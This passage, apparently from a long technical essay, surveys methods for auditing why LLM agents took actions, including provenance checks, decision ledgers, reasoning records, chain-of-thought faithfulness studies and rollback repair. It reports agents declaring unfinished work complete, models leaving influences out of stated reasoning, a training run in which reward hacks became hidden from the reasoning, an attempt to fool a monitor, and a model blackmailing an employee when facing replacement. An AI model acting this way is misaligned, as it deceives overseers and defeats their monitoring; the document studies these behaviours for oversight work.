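The TMS marks each statement "in" (believed) or "out" (not believed). When the wholesaler learns that T7 is false, "T7 is accurate" goes out, and so does "Vendor A is down". The first justification for using Vendor B then fails, but the second still holds, so "use Vendor B" and "place O18" stay in. If the wholesaler also learns that the manager's note was not an order, both of those go out too.

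A justification can also depend on the absence of something. For example, the problem solver might accept any ticket unless somebody has corrected it. Correcting T7 would then put "Vendor A is down" out without anyone having to delete the ticket.

Doyle's system holds one consistent set of beliefs at a time and has to update it whenever the problem solver explores a different possibility. De Kleer's *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986) removed this restriction by giving each statement a label that lists the sets of assumptions under which it holds. An assumption is a statement that the problem solver accepts without deriving it from others.

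Let t, c, s and m again stand for the ticket, Vendor B's certificate, its catalogue entry and the manager's note. The system works out labels as follows:

1. The label of an assumption contains one set, with only that assumption in it.
2. For a conclusion that needs several statements together, the system takes one set from each statement's label and merges them, in every possible combination.
3. For a conclusion with several justifications, it collects the sets from all of them.
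4. It deletes any set that contains a smaller set from the same label, and any set that it knows to be contradictory.

The label of "place O18" is therefore {t, c, s} and {m}. These sets are also the witnesses for Vendor B in the database query, because merging and collecting correspond respectively to multiplication and addition in the polynomial t · c · s + m. De Kleer's label omits coefficients and exponents and keeps only the minimal witnesses.

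O18 still has support if all the members of at least one set are still acceptable. The auditor can check this without making the system derive anything again.

Contradictory assumptions cause little trouble. Suppose Vendor A writes that it is delivering as usual, and let *a* be the assumption that this is accurate. The system records that *t* and *a* can't both hold, and deletes every set of assumptions that contains both. A plan to buy half of P from Vendor B because of the flood and half from Vendor A because it is delivering as usual would lose its support. Conclusions that need only *t* or only *a* would keep their support until somebody found out which assumption was false.

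De Kleer wanted to save computation, not to support auditing. In one of his examples, a program has to find values for three variables, each of which can be 0 or 1. Trying all eight combinations takes 24 lengthy calculations. Ordinary backtracking, which abandons a combination as soon as it fails, takes 14, and eight of those are avoidable. A program that records what each result depended on can avoid most of the eight, because it neither repeats a calculation nor tries a combination already known to be contradictory.

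### What a language model doesn't supply

A truth maintenance system (TMS) computes its labels from justifications that the problem solver supplies. De Kleer warns of difficulties when the problem solver uses the stored beliefs to decide what to do next without reporting this to the TMS. When a program applies explicit rules, the justification for a conclusion is the rule it applied, so one record shows both what led to the conclusion and what supports it under those rules.

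The wholesaler's model produces the call that places O18 without listing the statements the call is based on. Nobody has divided the model's context into assumptions and conclusions, and premises the model learned in training may not be in the context.

The software could require the model to write a justification with every tool call, but the links in those justifications would be declared links. If the model left the low stock out of its justification for O18, O18 would still count as supported after somebody discovered that the warehouse held 400 units instead of 40.

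A TMS also assumes that a recorded justification applies whenever its statements are true. If "Vendor A is down" justified switching vendors yesterday, it justifies the same switch today. But a model that switched yesterday might not switch today if given the same ticket in a longer context. A record of yesterday's reasons therefore doesn't predict what the model will do, though it may still help someone judge whether yesterday's order was sensible.

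### Changing only the authority of a source

Some items in an agent's context may influence its decision even though they have no authority over it. Liao and colleagues give the example of an agent that must send a contract to Alice. Its context includes her address from a current directory, an old address from the agent's memory, and an outside note that names another recipient. Only the directory has authority over the address. If the agent uses the correct address, its action doesn't show whether the other two items had any effect.

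Authority can differ between parts of an action, so Liao and colleagues label each item separately for the choice of tool and for two of the tool's arguments. The wholesaler might likewise let a helpdesk ticket establish that a vendor is down, but let only the purchasing department authorise a cancellation. T7 would then have authority over a claim in the email but not over the cancellation of O17.

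In the comparison of trusted and untrusted sources, each added statement either supported the task's one correct action or competed with it. A line of text described the statement's source as either trusted and current or untrusted and external.

With competing statements, changing the source altered 5.4% of results on average, but the figures for the five open-weight models ranged from 0.8% for Qwen3-4B to 15.0% for DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

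Most of these changes were for the better. When the source of a competing statement went from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of results changed from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong. But the models didn't ignore untrusted statements:

| Competing statement | Wrong results |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| From an untrusted source | 9.5% |
| From a trusted source | 12.2% |

Marking the source as untrusted prevented only about half of the errors that the statement would otherwise have added.

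A further test removed some of the valid evidence. In one task, the user had authorised two bags for a flight, but an old stored preference was for four. Qwen3-4B chose two bags. It chose four when the user's authorisation was removed, and two again when the old preference was removed as well. The old preference visibly affected the choice only when the authorisation was missing. This pattern, in which the choice went from right to wrong and back to right, occurred in 2.4% of 12,120 comparisons.

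Liao and colleagues deliberately filled the tasks with conflicting evidence, so these rates don't show how often the problem occurs in ordinary use. The source was also given only as a line of text, and a model might respond differently to a statement that really arrived through an untrusted tool. The models were small or old by current standards.

The labels were hard to agree on. Three outside annotators applied the written rules to a sample of 300 decisions. They agreed on the exact label about 67% of the time, and their combined label matched the original in 79% of cases. A company that wants to know whether an agent relied on permitted evidence would first have to settle many such disagreements.

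### Checking for support before an action runs

She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, check for support before an agent acts. Their system, ProvenanceGuard, examines each proposed tool call that would change something outside the agent. It blocks the call unless the user's request, the tool descriptions and the earlier results justify it. A language model carries out three checks in turn:

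1. The tool must serve a step towards the user's request. If the user wants to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends him money fails.
2. Every argument that should come from the context must be derivable from it. An amount of $300 fails if the user wrote $30. An amount of $1,700 passes if the user owes two months' rent at $850.
3. The context must justify only one action. If the user writes "handle it" about a payment request, the agent could pay or decline, so it has to ask.

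For the third check, the software hides the proposed action from the model, which might otherwise look for reasons to approve it.

She and colleagues compared ProvenanceGuard with a single prompt that asks a model whether an action departs from what the user wanted. They used two sets of agent runs, and the figures are averages over 11 models:

| Measure | Runs | Single prompt | ProvenanceGuard |
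|---|---|---|---|
| Bad runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench | 148 | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Bad runs missed, WorkBench | 62 | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Good runs interrupted, Agent-SafetyBench | 34 | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs interrupted, WorkBench | 326 | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The Agent-SafetyBench runs mostly involve requests with missing information, which the third check is designed to catch. WorkBench has a broader mix of errors, and the benefit there depended on the model. With GPT-5, the single prompt missed 2.3% of the bad runs and ProvenanceGuard missed 7.4%. The small increase in interrupted good runs on Agent-SafetyBench was not statistically significant, but with only 34 such runs the test could easily have missed a real increase.

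The wholesaler's standing instruction allows the agent to buy from either vendor. On an ordinary morning, an order with either one would be justified, so the third check should make the agent ask a person. But if the agent takes T7 as true, Vendor A is ruled out and Vendor B is the only choice. The false ticket could therefore be the reason ProvenanceGuard allows O18.

The second check covers only arguments that should come from the context. It leaves out free text, such as the body of an email, because the agent is supposed to write that itself. So it would not examine the "two-day delay" in the email to the customer, even though the model may have guessed that figure. ProvenanceGuard also compares each call with the agent's own plan, so a call that fits a mistaken plan can pass.

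A pass means that the context contains support for the action, but the agent may not have used that support. For example, the quantity of 200 in O18 passes because it matches the quantity in O17, whether or not the model copied it from there.

### A ledger of authority and facts

ProvenanceGuard decides whether to allow an action, but an auditor may need to know months later which rules and facts the agent accepted as the basis for that action. *Correct Is Not Governed* (Salas, 2026) describes MATRIX, a layer of ordinary software that records the policies in force, the accepted facts, the decisions, the tasks that follow from them and the evidence that each task is finished. Each entry links to the entries it relied on, and the software never overwrites old entries. The model has the role of the problem solver in a TMS because it chooses which records justify a decision.

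Salas tested MATRIX with Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, on five invented policy decisions, with three runs of each. In the direct version, the model received the documents found by a search and returned an action and its sources. In the governed versions, a separate model call first chose the documents that applied, and MATRIX recorded them as accepted. One governed version ran this step only when the model's output indicated a need for it, and the other ran it every time.

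| Result | Direct | Governed on request | Always governed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with the expected action | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Runs that cited a document that didn't apply | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Model calls in total | 30 | 36 | 41 |

Anyone who checked only the actions would have rated all three versions perfect. The six faulty runs in the direct version came from two of the five decisions, each of which went wrong every time, so the evidence is limited. The governed versions also used an extra model call to judge which documents applied. Salas acknowledges that this call may account for some of the difference, in which case it would have helped even without a ledger.

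The next test examined whether the agent would declare work finished too early. The agent had six tasks to complete before approving a new vendor, and the evidence for one of them, a data-processing agreement, was inadequate. In the direct version, the model declared everything finished in all three runs, even though it had already reviewed its plan. MATRIX kept the task open each time. In a follow-up test, it asked for the missing evidence and closed the task only after receiving it.

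Salas also changed a privacy rule after the agent had carried out all six tasks. The comparison version had no record of which tasks depended on the rule, so it repeated all six. MATRIX followed its links and repeated only the one task the rule affected. Over three runs, MATRIX repeated 3 tasks and the comparison version repeated 18, and both ended up complying with the new rule. The difference was this large because only one task in six depended on the rule and the test supplied both the links and the news of the change. An agent that had to find its own dependencies might repeat tasks unnecessarily or miss one that it should have repeated.

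### A rule that blocked every valid case

If a required kind of document is missing, MATRIX can block the agent from making the decision. On Salas's own cases, Phi-4 never proposed asking a person in the 12 runs with a missing document, and MATRIX made it do so in all 12. The rule raised no false alarms in the 120 runs with complete documents.

Salas then tried a completeness rule on 30 bundles of documents that separate model sessions had prepared. Other sessions, which had not seen the rule, judged 23 of the bundles incomplete and 7 complete. MATRIX blocked all 30, so its 77% accuracy does not show that it could tell complete bundles from incomplete ones. After a revision, MATRIX let through only 3 of 20 complete bundles in a second set.

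The software had enforced the rule exactly as written, so the rule was at fault. The wholesaler could make a similar mistake by requiring a "vendor outage notice" before any change of vendor. This rule would work well on its author's own examples, then block a valid switch because the vendor had reported the outage in an ordinary email.

The reviewers in this test were also language models, and they disagreed about four of the 30 bundles. Human reviewers might have judged some bundles differently, but the rule would still have blocked every one they considered complete.

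### When the ledger records a wrong judgement

Salas acknowledges that such a ledger can faithfully preserve a wrong judgement. In two of the always-governed runs, the model chose an exception that didn't apply, and MATRIX stored it as accepted. MATRIX checks that the chosen documents came from the recorded search, but the model decides whether they apply. Both runs still ended in the expected action, so the mistake wasn't visible in the result.

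Salas replies that the ledger at least makes the judgement visible, so somebody can find and revise it. This is a good answer when the ledger contains a false fact. Suppose MATRIX had accepted "Vendor A is down" on the basis of T7 and linked O18 to it. The ledger would have been wrong from the start, but once somebody corrected the ticket, the software could follow the link and mark O18 for review.

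The answer is weaker when the link is wrong. Suppose the model switched vendors because of T7 but named the second-vendor policy as its authority for both the cancellation and the new order. The policy is valid and supports buying from Vendor B, so a reviewer would find little to object to in O18's entry. When the helpdesk corrected T7, no link would lead from the ticket to either action. O18 might still be worth keeping, but the policy didn't require the agent to cancel O17, and nobody would have a reason to recheck that cancellation.

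An auditor could find some of these cases by sampling ledger entries and rerunning the model without the record cited in each entry. If the model still takes the same action without the second-vendor policy, something else in its context may have been the reason.

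## The agent's stated reasons and evidence from inside the model

Rerunning a model without some item works best when the auditor already suspects that item. The wholesaler's auditor suspects ticket T7 because it turned out to be false, but in a run with hundreds of tool results, an auditor may have no obvious suspect. The agent's stated reasons could point to one. Many models already write out some reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and software can prompt them for more. The auditor then has to find out whether those reasons produced the action.

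### A record of intent, observation and inference

In *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*, Vispute and Kadam (2026) propose that agents record their reasons in a fixed format as they work. In their example, an agent investigates why programs can't connect to a database that runs on three machines. In one run, it checks the listeners (the programs that accept connections on each machine) because it is working through the infrastructure layer by layer, and in another because it has noticed "TNS" in an error message. The tool call is the same in both runs, so an auditor who sees only the calls can't tell which reason the agent had.

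The proposed Agent Execution Record has separate fields for the agent's intent, its reading of the result and the effect on its strategy. The first two steps of the example look roughly like this:

| Field | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Look up the database's network name, to rule out a naming fault | Check every listener to find the failing machine |
| Tool result | Three addresses | Machines 1 and 2 fine, no listener on machine 3 |
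| Observation | Naming works and all three addresses respond | Machine 3's listener is down, which explains the failures |
| Inference | Move on to the listeners | Immediate cause found, root cause still unknown, so change the plan |

The agent then writes a second version of its plan, with a pointer to step 2 as the reason for the change. It eventually finds that machine 3 had run out of memory. The record ends with this conclusion, the agent's confidence in it, the steps that support it and the alternatives the agent rejected.

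A record like this would help show whether order O18 depended on the cancellation of O17 or whether the order and the cancellation came from the same plan. An intent such as "replace the 200 units lost with O17" would suggest that O18 depended on the cancellation, while a plan to move product P to Vendor B, written after step 1, would suggest a common cause.

Vispute and Kadam are mainly interested in patterns across many runs. A company might want to know how often its agent changes its plan after the first step, or how often experts disagree with verdicts the agent gave with confidence below 0.7. Fixed fields, unlike free text, make such questions easy to answer with an ordinary query.

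### Could somebody rebuild the reasons later?

Vispute and Kadam argue that nobody can, in general, faithfully reconstruct these fields from an agent's saved state. The saved state consists of the message history, the software's internal values and the tool calls with their results. It includes the full text of every model response. Their argument has three steps:

1. Different intents can lead to the same tool call, as in the two runs above.
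2. A tool result doesn't contain the agent's interpretation of it, and extracting that from the surrounding text is error-prone.
3. The agent may not write down how a result changed its strategy. If it does, the wording varies with the model and the prompt, so reasons extracted from 1,000 runs would be hard to compare.

The first step would prove the claim only if two runs had the same saved state but different reasons. A model's computation before its next word depends only on its weights and its context. If the same model received the same text in both runs, it computed the same thing, apart from rounding, so there was no difference in reasons to record. If the reasons did differ, some earlier text must have differed too, such as a plan to check each layer in turn, and an auditor could find that text in the saved state.

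The example therefore shows only the weaker claim that tool calls alone don't determine an agent's reasons. This claim matters most when a log leaves out the model's reasoning or stores it in a form the customer can't read, as Codex does. Keeping the reasoning as readable text would also solve that problem, without new fields.

The second and third steps describe a task that is hard to do well but not impossible. A language model could read a finished log and fill in the same fields in the same format. It would make mistakes, but so would an agent filling them in during the run, and only a test could show which entries are more accurate. Vispute and Kadam plan to have experts rate the stated intent of 50 randomly chosen steps, but they report no results. They say they don't consider reconstruction logically impossible. They offer a plausibility argument that recording reasons during the run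 is more reliable and gives more uniform data.

### A wrong reading in a well-kept record

The agent makes a mistake in the worked example. In step 1, it used nslookup, a tool that returns the addresses behind a network name. It recorded that all three addresses were responding, and in its verdict it ruled out a network fault because all machines were reachable. But nslookup doesn't contact the addresses it returns, so its output supports neither statement. Vispute and Kadam don't mention the mistake. It is easy to find in the record, where the result and the agent's misreading appear next to each other. An auditor with only the tool calls couldn't know that the agent had read the result this way.

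The record's list of supporting evidence is also incomplete. It includes steps 2, 3 and 4 but omits step 1 as exploratory, even though the agent rejected both alternatives because of step 1. If someone later found an error in the step 1 lookup, the list would not show them that the verdict depended on it.

Software can check part of such a record. Vispute and Kadam log tool requests, shell commands and file changes where the agent can't alter them, then compare these logs with the agent's account. The comparison catches an agent that reports a search in Montreal but sends a request for Ashburn. If an agent says it ruled out a naming fault, the comparison can also show whether it used any tool that could do so. It can't show whether the stated intent was real, and Vispute and Kadam acknowledge that an agent may make up a coherent story afterwards. The reasons remain what Wang and colleagues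 call declared links.

### Planted influences

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons omit something by adding a known influence to the prompt and checking whether the model mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biases to prompts, such as an expert's supposed answer. The biases changed the models' answers, but the models' written explanations didn't mention them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave reasoning models hints about multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

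*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and again with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a hint changed the answer, the share of cases in which the model acknowledged it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did. The low rates reported in 2025 therefore don't apply to all reasoning models, but even the best of the 12 failed to acknowledge the hint in about one in ten of these cases.

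Hints that made it seem the model had already given a certain answer were acknowledged least often, at 35.5%. This is a bad sign for audits of agents, because an agent's context is full of its own earlier outputs. The wholesaler's agent cancelled O17 partly because of a remark it made in step 1, but it might well cite the ticket and leave out the remark when explaining why.

These percentages are approximate. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart, and that for one kind of hint, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance. Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint, in which case the hint had no influence for the model to acknowledge.

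The amount of text in the log matters too. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) separates the reasoning from the visible answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had an effect. It uses keywords to count mentions of the hint, which is a weaker test than requiring the text to say that the hint influenced the answer.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
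| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

An auditor with the full reasoning would have seen the hint mentioned in about 88% of these cases, compared with 33% for an auditor with only the answers. A company that deletes its agents' reasoning to save space would lose most of these mentions.

Ticket T7 differs from a planted hint because reading tickets is part of the agent's job, and there is no obvious reason the model would hide it. But a model may not be more likely to mention an input because it was useful. Young describes a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

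### The Gemini 4 Argon result

Training can make the omissions more common. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

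Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that signs of hacking in the solutions increased by 26% while words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, then for every 100 hacks at the start, silent ones rose from about 11 to 46 and open ones fell only from 89 to 80.

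In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from grading, the model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause. However, Google studied only one small run, which was not part of any production model. The result also fits earlier work. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) found that reading a model's reasoning can reveal far more hacking than watching its actions and outputs, and warned against training that teaches models to hide it.

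The wholesaler doesn't train its model, but it could create a mild version of the same pressure by trying several prompts and keeping the one whose "reason" fields drew the fewest objections from reviewers. The resulting agent might make better decisions, or it might make the same decisions and describe them more acceptably.

### Reasoning that the task requires

The usual reply is that written reasoning is most informative when the model can't do the task without it, because a model that has to write out its steps can't easily omit them. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes an experiment by Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind in which a model had to solve a hard science question while making its reasoning look as if it concerned another subject, such as chemistry instead of biology. Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Pro both failed to fool a monitor unless they had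 help.

Mouseli and Moayedi (2026), in *Computation, Not Memory*, tested how written reasoning affects an agent's actions. The agent has to move unlocked log files to an archive without touching any locked file. Occasional messages announce that a file's lock has changed but don't give its new state, so the agent has to work it out from the history so far, which stays in the context throughout. Without written reasoning, 22.8% of Qwen3-8B's attempts to move or delete a file targeted a locked one. With reasoning, between 1.4% and 2.3% did. For Qwen3.5-9B, the figure fell from 15.2% without reasoning to between 3.4% and 4.8% with it.

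In this task, the content of the written reasoning influenced the agent's actions. Neither a row of dots as long as the reasoning nor a correct table of all the locks brought the same benefit. When Mouseli and Moayedi inserted reasoning from a history in which one lock was different, the agent acted on the inserted text even though it contradicted the evidence in its own context.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an arithmetic experiment in which intermediate thoughts had this effect only in larger models, and suggests that faithful reasoning may require a large model. But Mouseli and Moayedi found the benefit in every size of Qwen3 they tried, from 0.6 billion parameters up, so the effect may depend heavily on the task.

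Their result supports recording a reason before the action. Text before a tool call is in the context when the model makes the call, so it can affect the call. If the agent fills in the "intent" field after the tool has returned, the entry can't have caused the call. For the wholesaler, this would mean having the agent write its reason for cancelling O17 before it chooses the tool.

The experiment with inserted text would not settle whether T7 caused the cancellation, because it tests whether the reasoning influenced the action but not whether the context influenced the reasoning. Suppose the agent wrote "relying on a single vendor is risky, so I'll cancel O17". That sentence could have caused the cancellation, but the model might have written it only because it had just read about a flood.

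### Old reasons that stay in the context

Recorded reasons can also cause new mistakes if the agent sees them again. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) points out that most studies of faithful reasoning don't cover agents, whose earlier reasoning can persist and guide later decisions. Mouseli and Moayedi measured one such effect in 75 situations they chose because the agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked. They then announced a change that locked the file. When Qwen3-8B acted without fresh reasoning, it moved the locked file 10 times when its old notes were absent and 31 times when they were present. When it reasoned afresh with the notes present, it still moved the file 21 times.

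All 21 errors involved a file whose lock had also changed earlier, so the model may have confused the two announcements. In a rerun, numbering the announcements and explaining that each was a separate event cut the errors from 26 to 13. The wholesaler could take a similar precaution by having its software remove old entries or clearly mark them as out of date. Otherwise, if the helpdesk corrects T7 while the agent is still working, an old entry such as "Vendor A can't deliver" may keep influencing the agent.

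### How much can models do without writing?

The argument from necessity covers fewer tasks as models improve. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates the task length, in human working time, at which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fails half the time without written reasoning. That length is probably 15 to 40 minutes. The same team's median prediction, using data up to April 2026, had been that models could pass seven minutes by 2028. An experienced buyer who reads "Vendor A's plant is flooded" needs perhaps a minute to think of Vendor B. A model like Astra could make that choice without writing anything, so any reasons it did write would not have been necessary for making the choice.

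OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* found most leading models "fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable", meaning that someone reading their reasoning could usually detect certain behaviour. Longer reasoning generally revealed more. The study also found that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its output, did little to reduce monitorability at the scale used at the time. But The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which reports a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models. In December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that let people oversee agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

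An auditor can still use stated reasons as leads. If the agent writes that it cancelled O17 because of the flood, T7 is the first thing to remove in a rerun. But T7 may have influenced the cancellation even if the log never mentions it.

### Which sentence made the difference

In *Thought Anchors* (2025), Bogdan and colleagues use resampling to measure how much each sentence of a model's reasoning affects the final answer. They have the model continue many times from just before a sentence and many times from just after it. From the first group, they keep only the continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from the original. If the two groups end in different answers, the original sentence affected the answer.

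Suppose the wholesaler's agent wrote "Vendor A won't be able to deliver" before step 3. The agent cancels order O17 in 98 of 100 continuations sampled from just after this sentence. In another 100 sampled from just before it, the agent writes something equivalent 70 times. In the other 30 it writes something different, such as "I should ask Vendor A first", and cancels the order in 6 of them. Writing this sentence rather than something different therefore raised the chance of cancellation from about 20% to 98%. The same test might show that a remark about the stock level made no difference.

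Bogdan and colleagues found that, on mathematics problems, sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered earlier work tended to be more influential than those that carried out a calculation. If the same holds for agents, an auditor should look first at the points where the agent made or changed a plan. Vispute and Kadam's record marks these points.

Macar and colleagues applied the method to an agent's decisions in *Thought Branches* (2025). In their scenarios, a model that works with a company's email learns that it will be replaced, and sometimes blackmails an employee. The model often writes in its reasoning that it wants to survive, but resampling those sentences had little effect on how often it blackmailed the employee. Survival was the most striking motive in the text, and an auditor who only read the reasoning would probably have picked it, but it apparently did not drive the blackmail.

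After a sentence is removed, a model may write the same idea again two sentences later, so simple resampling can make the removed sentence look unimportant. Macar and colleagues therefore keep resampling until the idea stays out. Some planning sentences were hard to remove this way but had large effects once they were gone.

*Project Ariadne* (2026) instead replaces one of an agent's thoughts with a contradictory one, then continues the run to see whether the answer changes. This takes fewer runs than resampling, but the model might never have written the new thought itself and may react to how unusual it is. Macar and colleagues found that such edits had smaller and less stable effects than resampling. An unchanged answer after an edit is therefore weak evidence that the original thought had no effect on the answer.

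### Inside one forward pass

Resampling uses only the text that goes into the model and the text that comes out. Attribution graphs describe what happens inside the model during a single forward pass, the computation that produces one token. Anthropic published them in 2025 in *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

Researchers using this method first train a substitute for part of the model. The substitute's internal units, called features, are easier to interpret. One feature might respond to mentions of Texas. The researchers then run the model on a prompt and record which features are active. They calculate how much each active feature contributed to later ones and to the output, and discard the weak connections. The remaining connections form a graph that leads from the words of the prompt through a series of features to the next token.

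In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph leads from "Dallas" to features for Texas, and from there to "Austin". The researchers checked this by replacing the Texas features with those for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". The check is important because the graph describes the substitute model, which may not work exactly like the original.

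In another example, the researchers asked the model to add 36 and 59. It used two paths in parallel, one for the approximate size of the sum and one for its last digit. When they asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method gives the right answer, but the model had not used it.

For the wholesaler, the token to explain would be the "B" in "Vendor B". A graph might show features for floods and unavailable suppliers leading to it. But if the model had already written "I'll order from Vendor B instead", the graph would probably lead mainly to that sentence, since the model could copy the name from it. The auditor would then need another graph to explain that sentence.

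The original method also takes as given which earlier words the model attends to, so its graphs don't explain why the model attended to T7 and ignored the stock figure, which an auditor may want to know. Anthropic's researchers reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that a prompt of only tens of words could take a few hours to understand.

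A simpler technique is a probe, a small program trained to read one piece of information from the model's internal activity. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) shows that a probe can detect whether a task requires a tool, even when the agent makes the wrong choice about calling one. This is useful for improving agents, but auditors need to be careful with probes, because a model can hold information that has no effect on what it does. If a probe found "Vendor A is unavailable" inside the wholesaler's model, that would not show that the model cancelled O17 for that reason.

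Questioning the model afterwards may also fail to reveal why it acted. Mouseli and Moayedi asked their agents whether a file was locked and compared the answers with the agents' actions. When the agents did not write out their reasoning, their answers and actions depended on different parts of the prompt. The wholesaler's agent might truthfully report that it considers Vendor A unavailable but have cancelled O17 for another reason.

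### Actions many calls apart

An attribution graph explains one token, and resampling measures the effect of one sentence. An auditor usually asks about two actions with many model calls between them, such as reading T7 in step 1 and sending the email in step 5. If the agent wrote 200 tokens in each of its five steps, the run contains 1,000 forward passes, and interpreting a graph for each one would take months at the pace Anthropic's researchers described.

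Joining a few well-chosen graphs would be quicker but could give the wrong answer. In both models and programs, a third step can depend on a second, and the second on a first, without the third depending on the first. To find the overall effect, the auditor has to remove the ticket and replay the run. The graphs can then help explain how the effect came about.

Most companies couldn't produce the graphs anyway, because they require access to the model's internal activity, which providers of hosted models don't normally give customers. Resampling a sentence requires the full reasoning text and a way to restart the model partway through it, but the customer may have only a summary. The provider could run both tests for the wholesaler if it still had the model and the complete context of each call.

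Memory also interrupts the trace. If the agent placed an order because of a note about Vendor A that it had saved in an earlier run, a graph for that order could lead back to the words of the note but no further. The auditor would have to find the earlier run, restore its context and start again from there.

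## Undoing a decision and the actions that rest on it

Suppose the helpdesk discovers at noon that ticket T7 was false. The wholesaler has to decide which of the agent's actions to withdraw, which to keep and which to redo. This tests any dependency record in practice, because the wholesaler will leave damage in place if the record is missing a link, and will undo good work if it includes a link that shouldn't be there.

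To make the test harder, suppose the agent also saved the note that Vendor A is unreliable that morning, and read the office printer ticket and booked a repair. It wrote a reason next to each action: the flood for the cancellation and the note, low stock for O18, Vendor B's delivery time for the email, and the printer ticket for the repair. Repeated replays without T7 have since shown which actions depended on it.

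| Action after reading T7 | Depended on T7 | Foreign keys select it | Full read set selects it | Stated reasons select it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock check | no | no | yes | no |
| Cancellation of O17 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Order O18 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Email to the customer | yes | no | yes | no |
| Note about Vendor A | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Printer repair | no | no | yes | no |

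Following the foreign keys finds none of the four actions that depended on the ticket. Following the read set finds all four but also includes two that did not depend on it, as a forward slice would. Following the stated reasons includes no unrelated actions but misses the order and the email. If the wholesaler relied on the stated reasons alone, it would reinstate O17, leave O18 open and receive 400 units of P.

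Repeating the stock check costs nothing, but cancelling the repair might incur a fee and would leave the office without a printer. A surplus entry takes a minute or two of a buyer's time if the buyer reviews the list first, but becomes a new mistake if software reverses every entry automatically. Suppose leaving an unsound order in place costs €2,000 and cancelling a sound one costs €500. If nobody can be consulted, the software should cancel an order when the probability p that it is unsound is above 20%, because then 2,000p > 500(1 − p).

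O18 depended on the false ticket, but the second-vendor policy may still justify it. A repair method therefore has to find what depended on the error and then check whether something else supports each item. For a database query, setting t to 0 in the polynomial does both.

### Repair by following the links

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) attempt this for agents with long-term memory in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*. (They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who surveyed agent traces.) In one case, a shopping agent has a false memory that StoreC charges $88.67 for a product, so it recommends StoreB at $66.95. StoreC's real price is $63.99. Deleting the false memory isn't enough, because the agent would still have the result of its price comparison.

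Their method, dependency-guided rollback repair, starts after somebody has identified the faulty memory. Take the later run that read the note about Vendor A and saved a second one, "Vendor B is our regular source for P". Suppose the agent also concluded in that run that Vendor B was the better choice, and planned and placed order O19. When a buyer reports that the first note is false, the repair has five steps:

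1. **Build the graph.** The nodes are the user's requests, the memories and the steps of the run, such as claims, plans, tool calls and answers. The software draws links from identifiers in the log, which show what each step cited and which memories it wrote. It also links each step to the next, but only to record their order.
2. **Trace forward.** Starting from the false note, the software follows every link except those that record only order. It reaches the claim about Vendor B, the plan, O19 and the second note. It doesn't reach a printer repair that merely came later.
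3. **Look for independent support.** The software keeps a claim, plan, answer or memory change if it cites at least one source that the tracing did not reach. The user's request doesn't count as a source. A tool call shares the fate of its plan, and one rescued step can't rescue another.
4. **Invalidate.** The software deletes the false note and marks every unsupported step as invalid. It also quarantines some of the memories that came from the false one, which keeps them for auditors but hides them from the agent.
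5. **Replay selectively.** The software reruns the invalid steps that could have affected the final answer, in their original order, and has the agent write a new answer.

The rule in step 4 quarantines an unsupported memory only if it repeats a number, identifier, date or status word that appears in the false memory and in no sound one. The memory "Vendor B is our regular source for P" repeats none of these, so it would stay in use.

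### How long the repairs lasted

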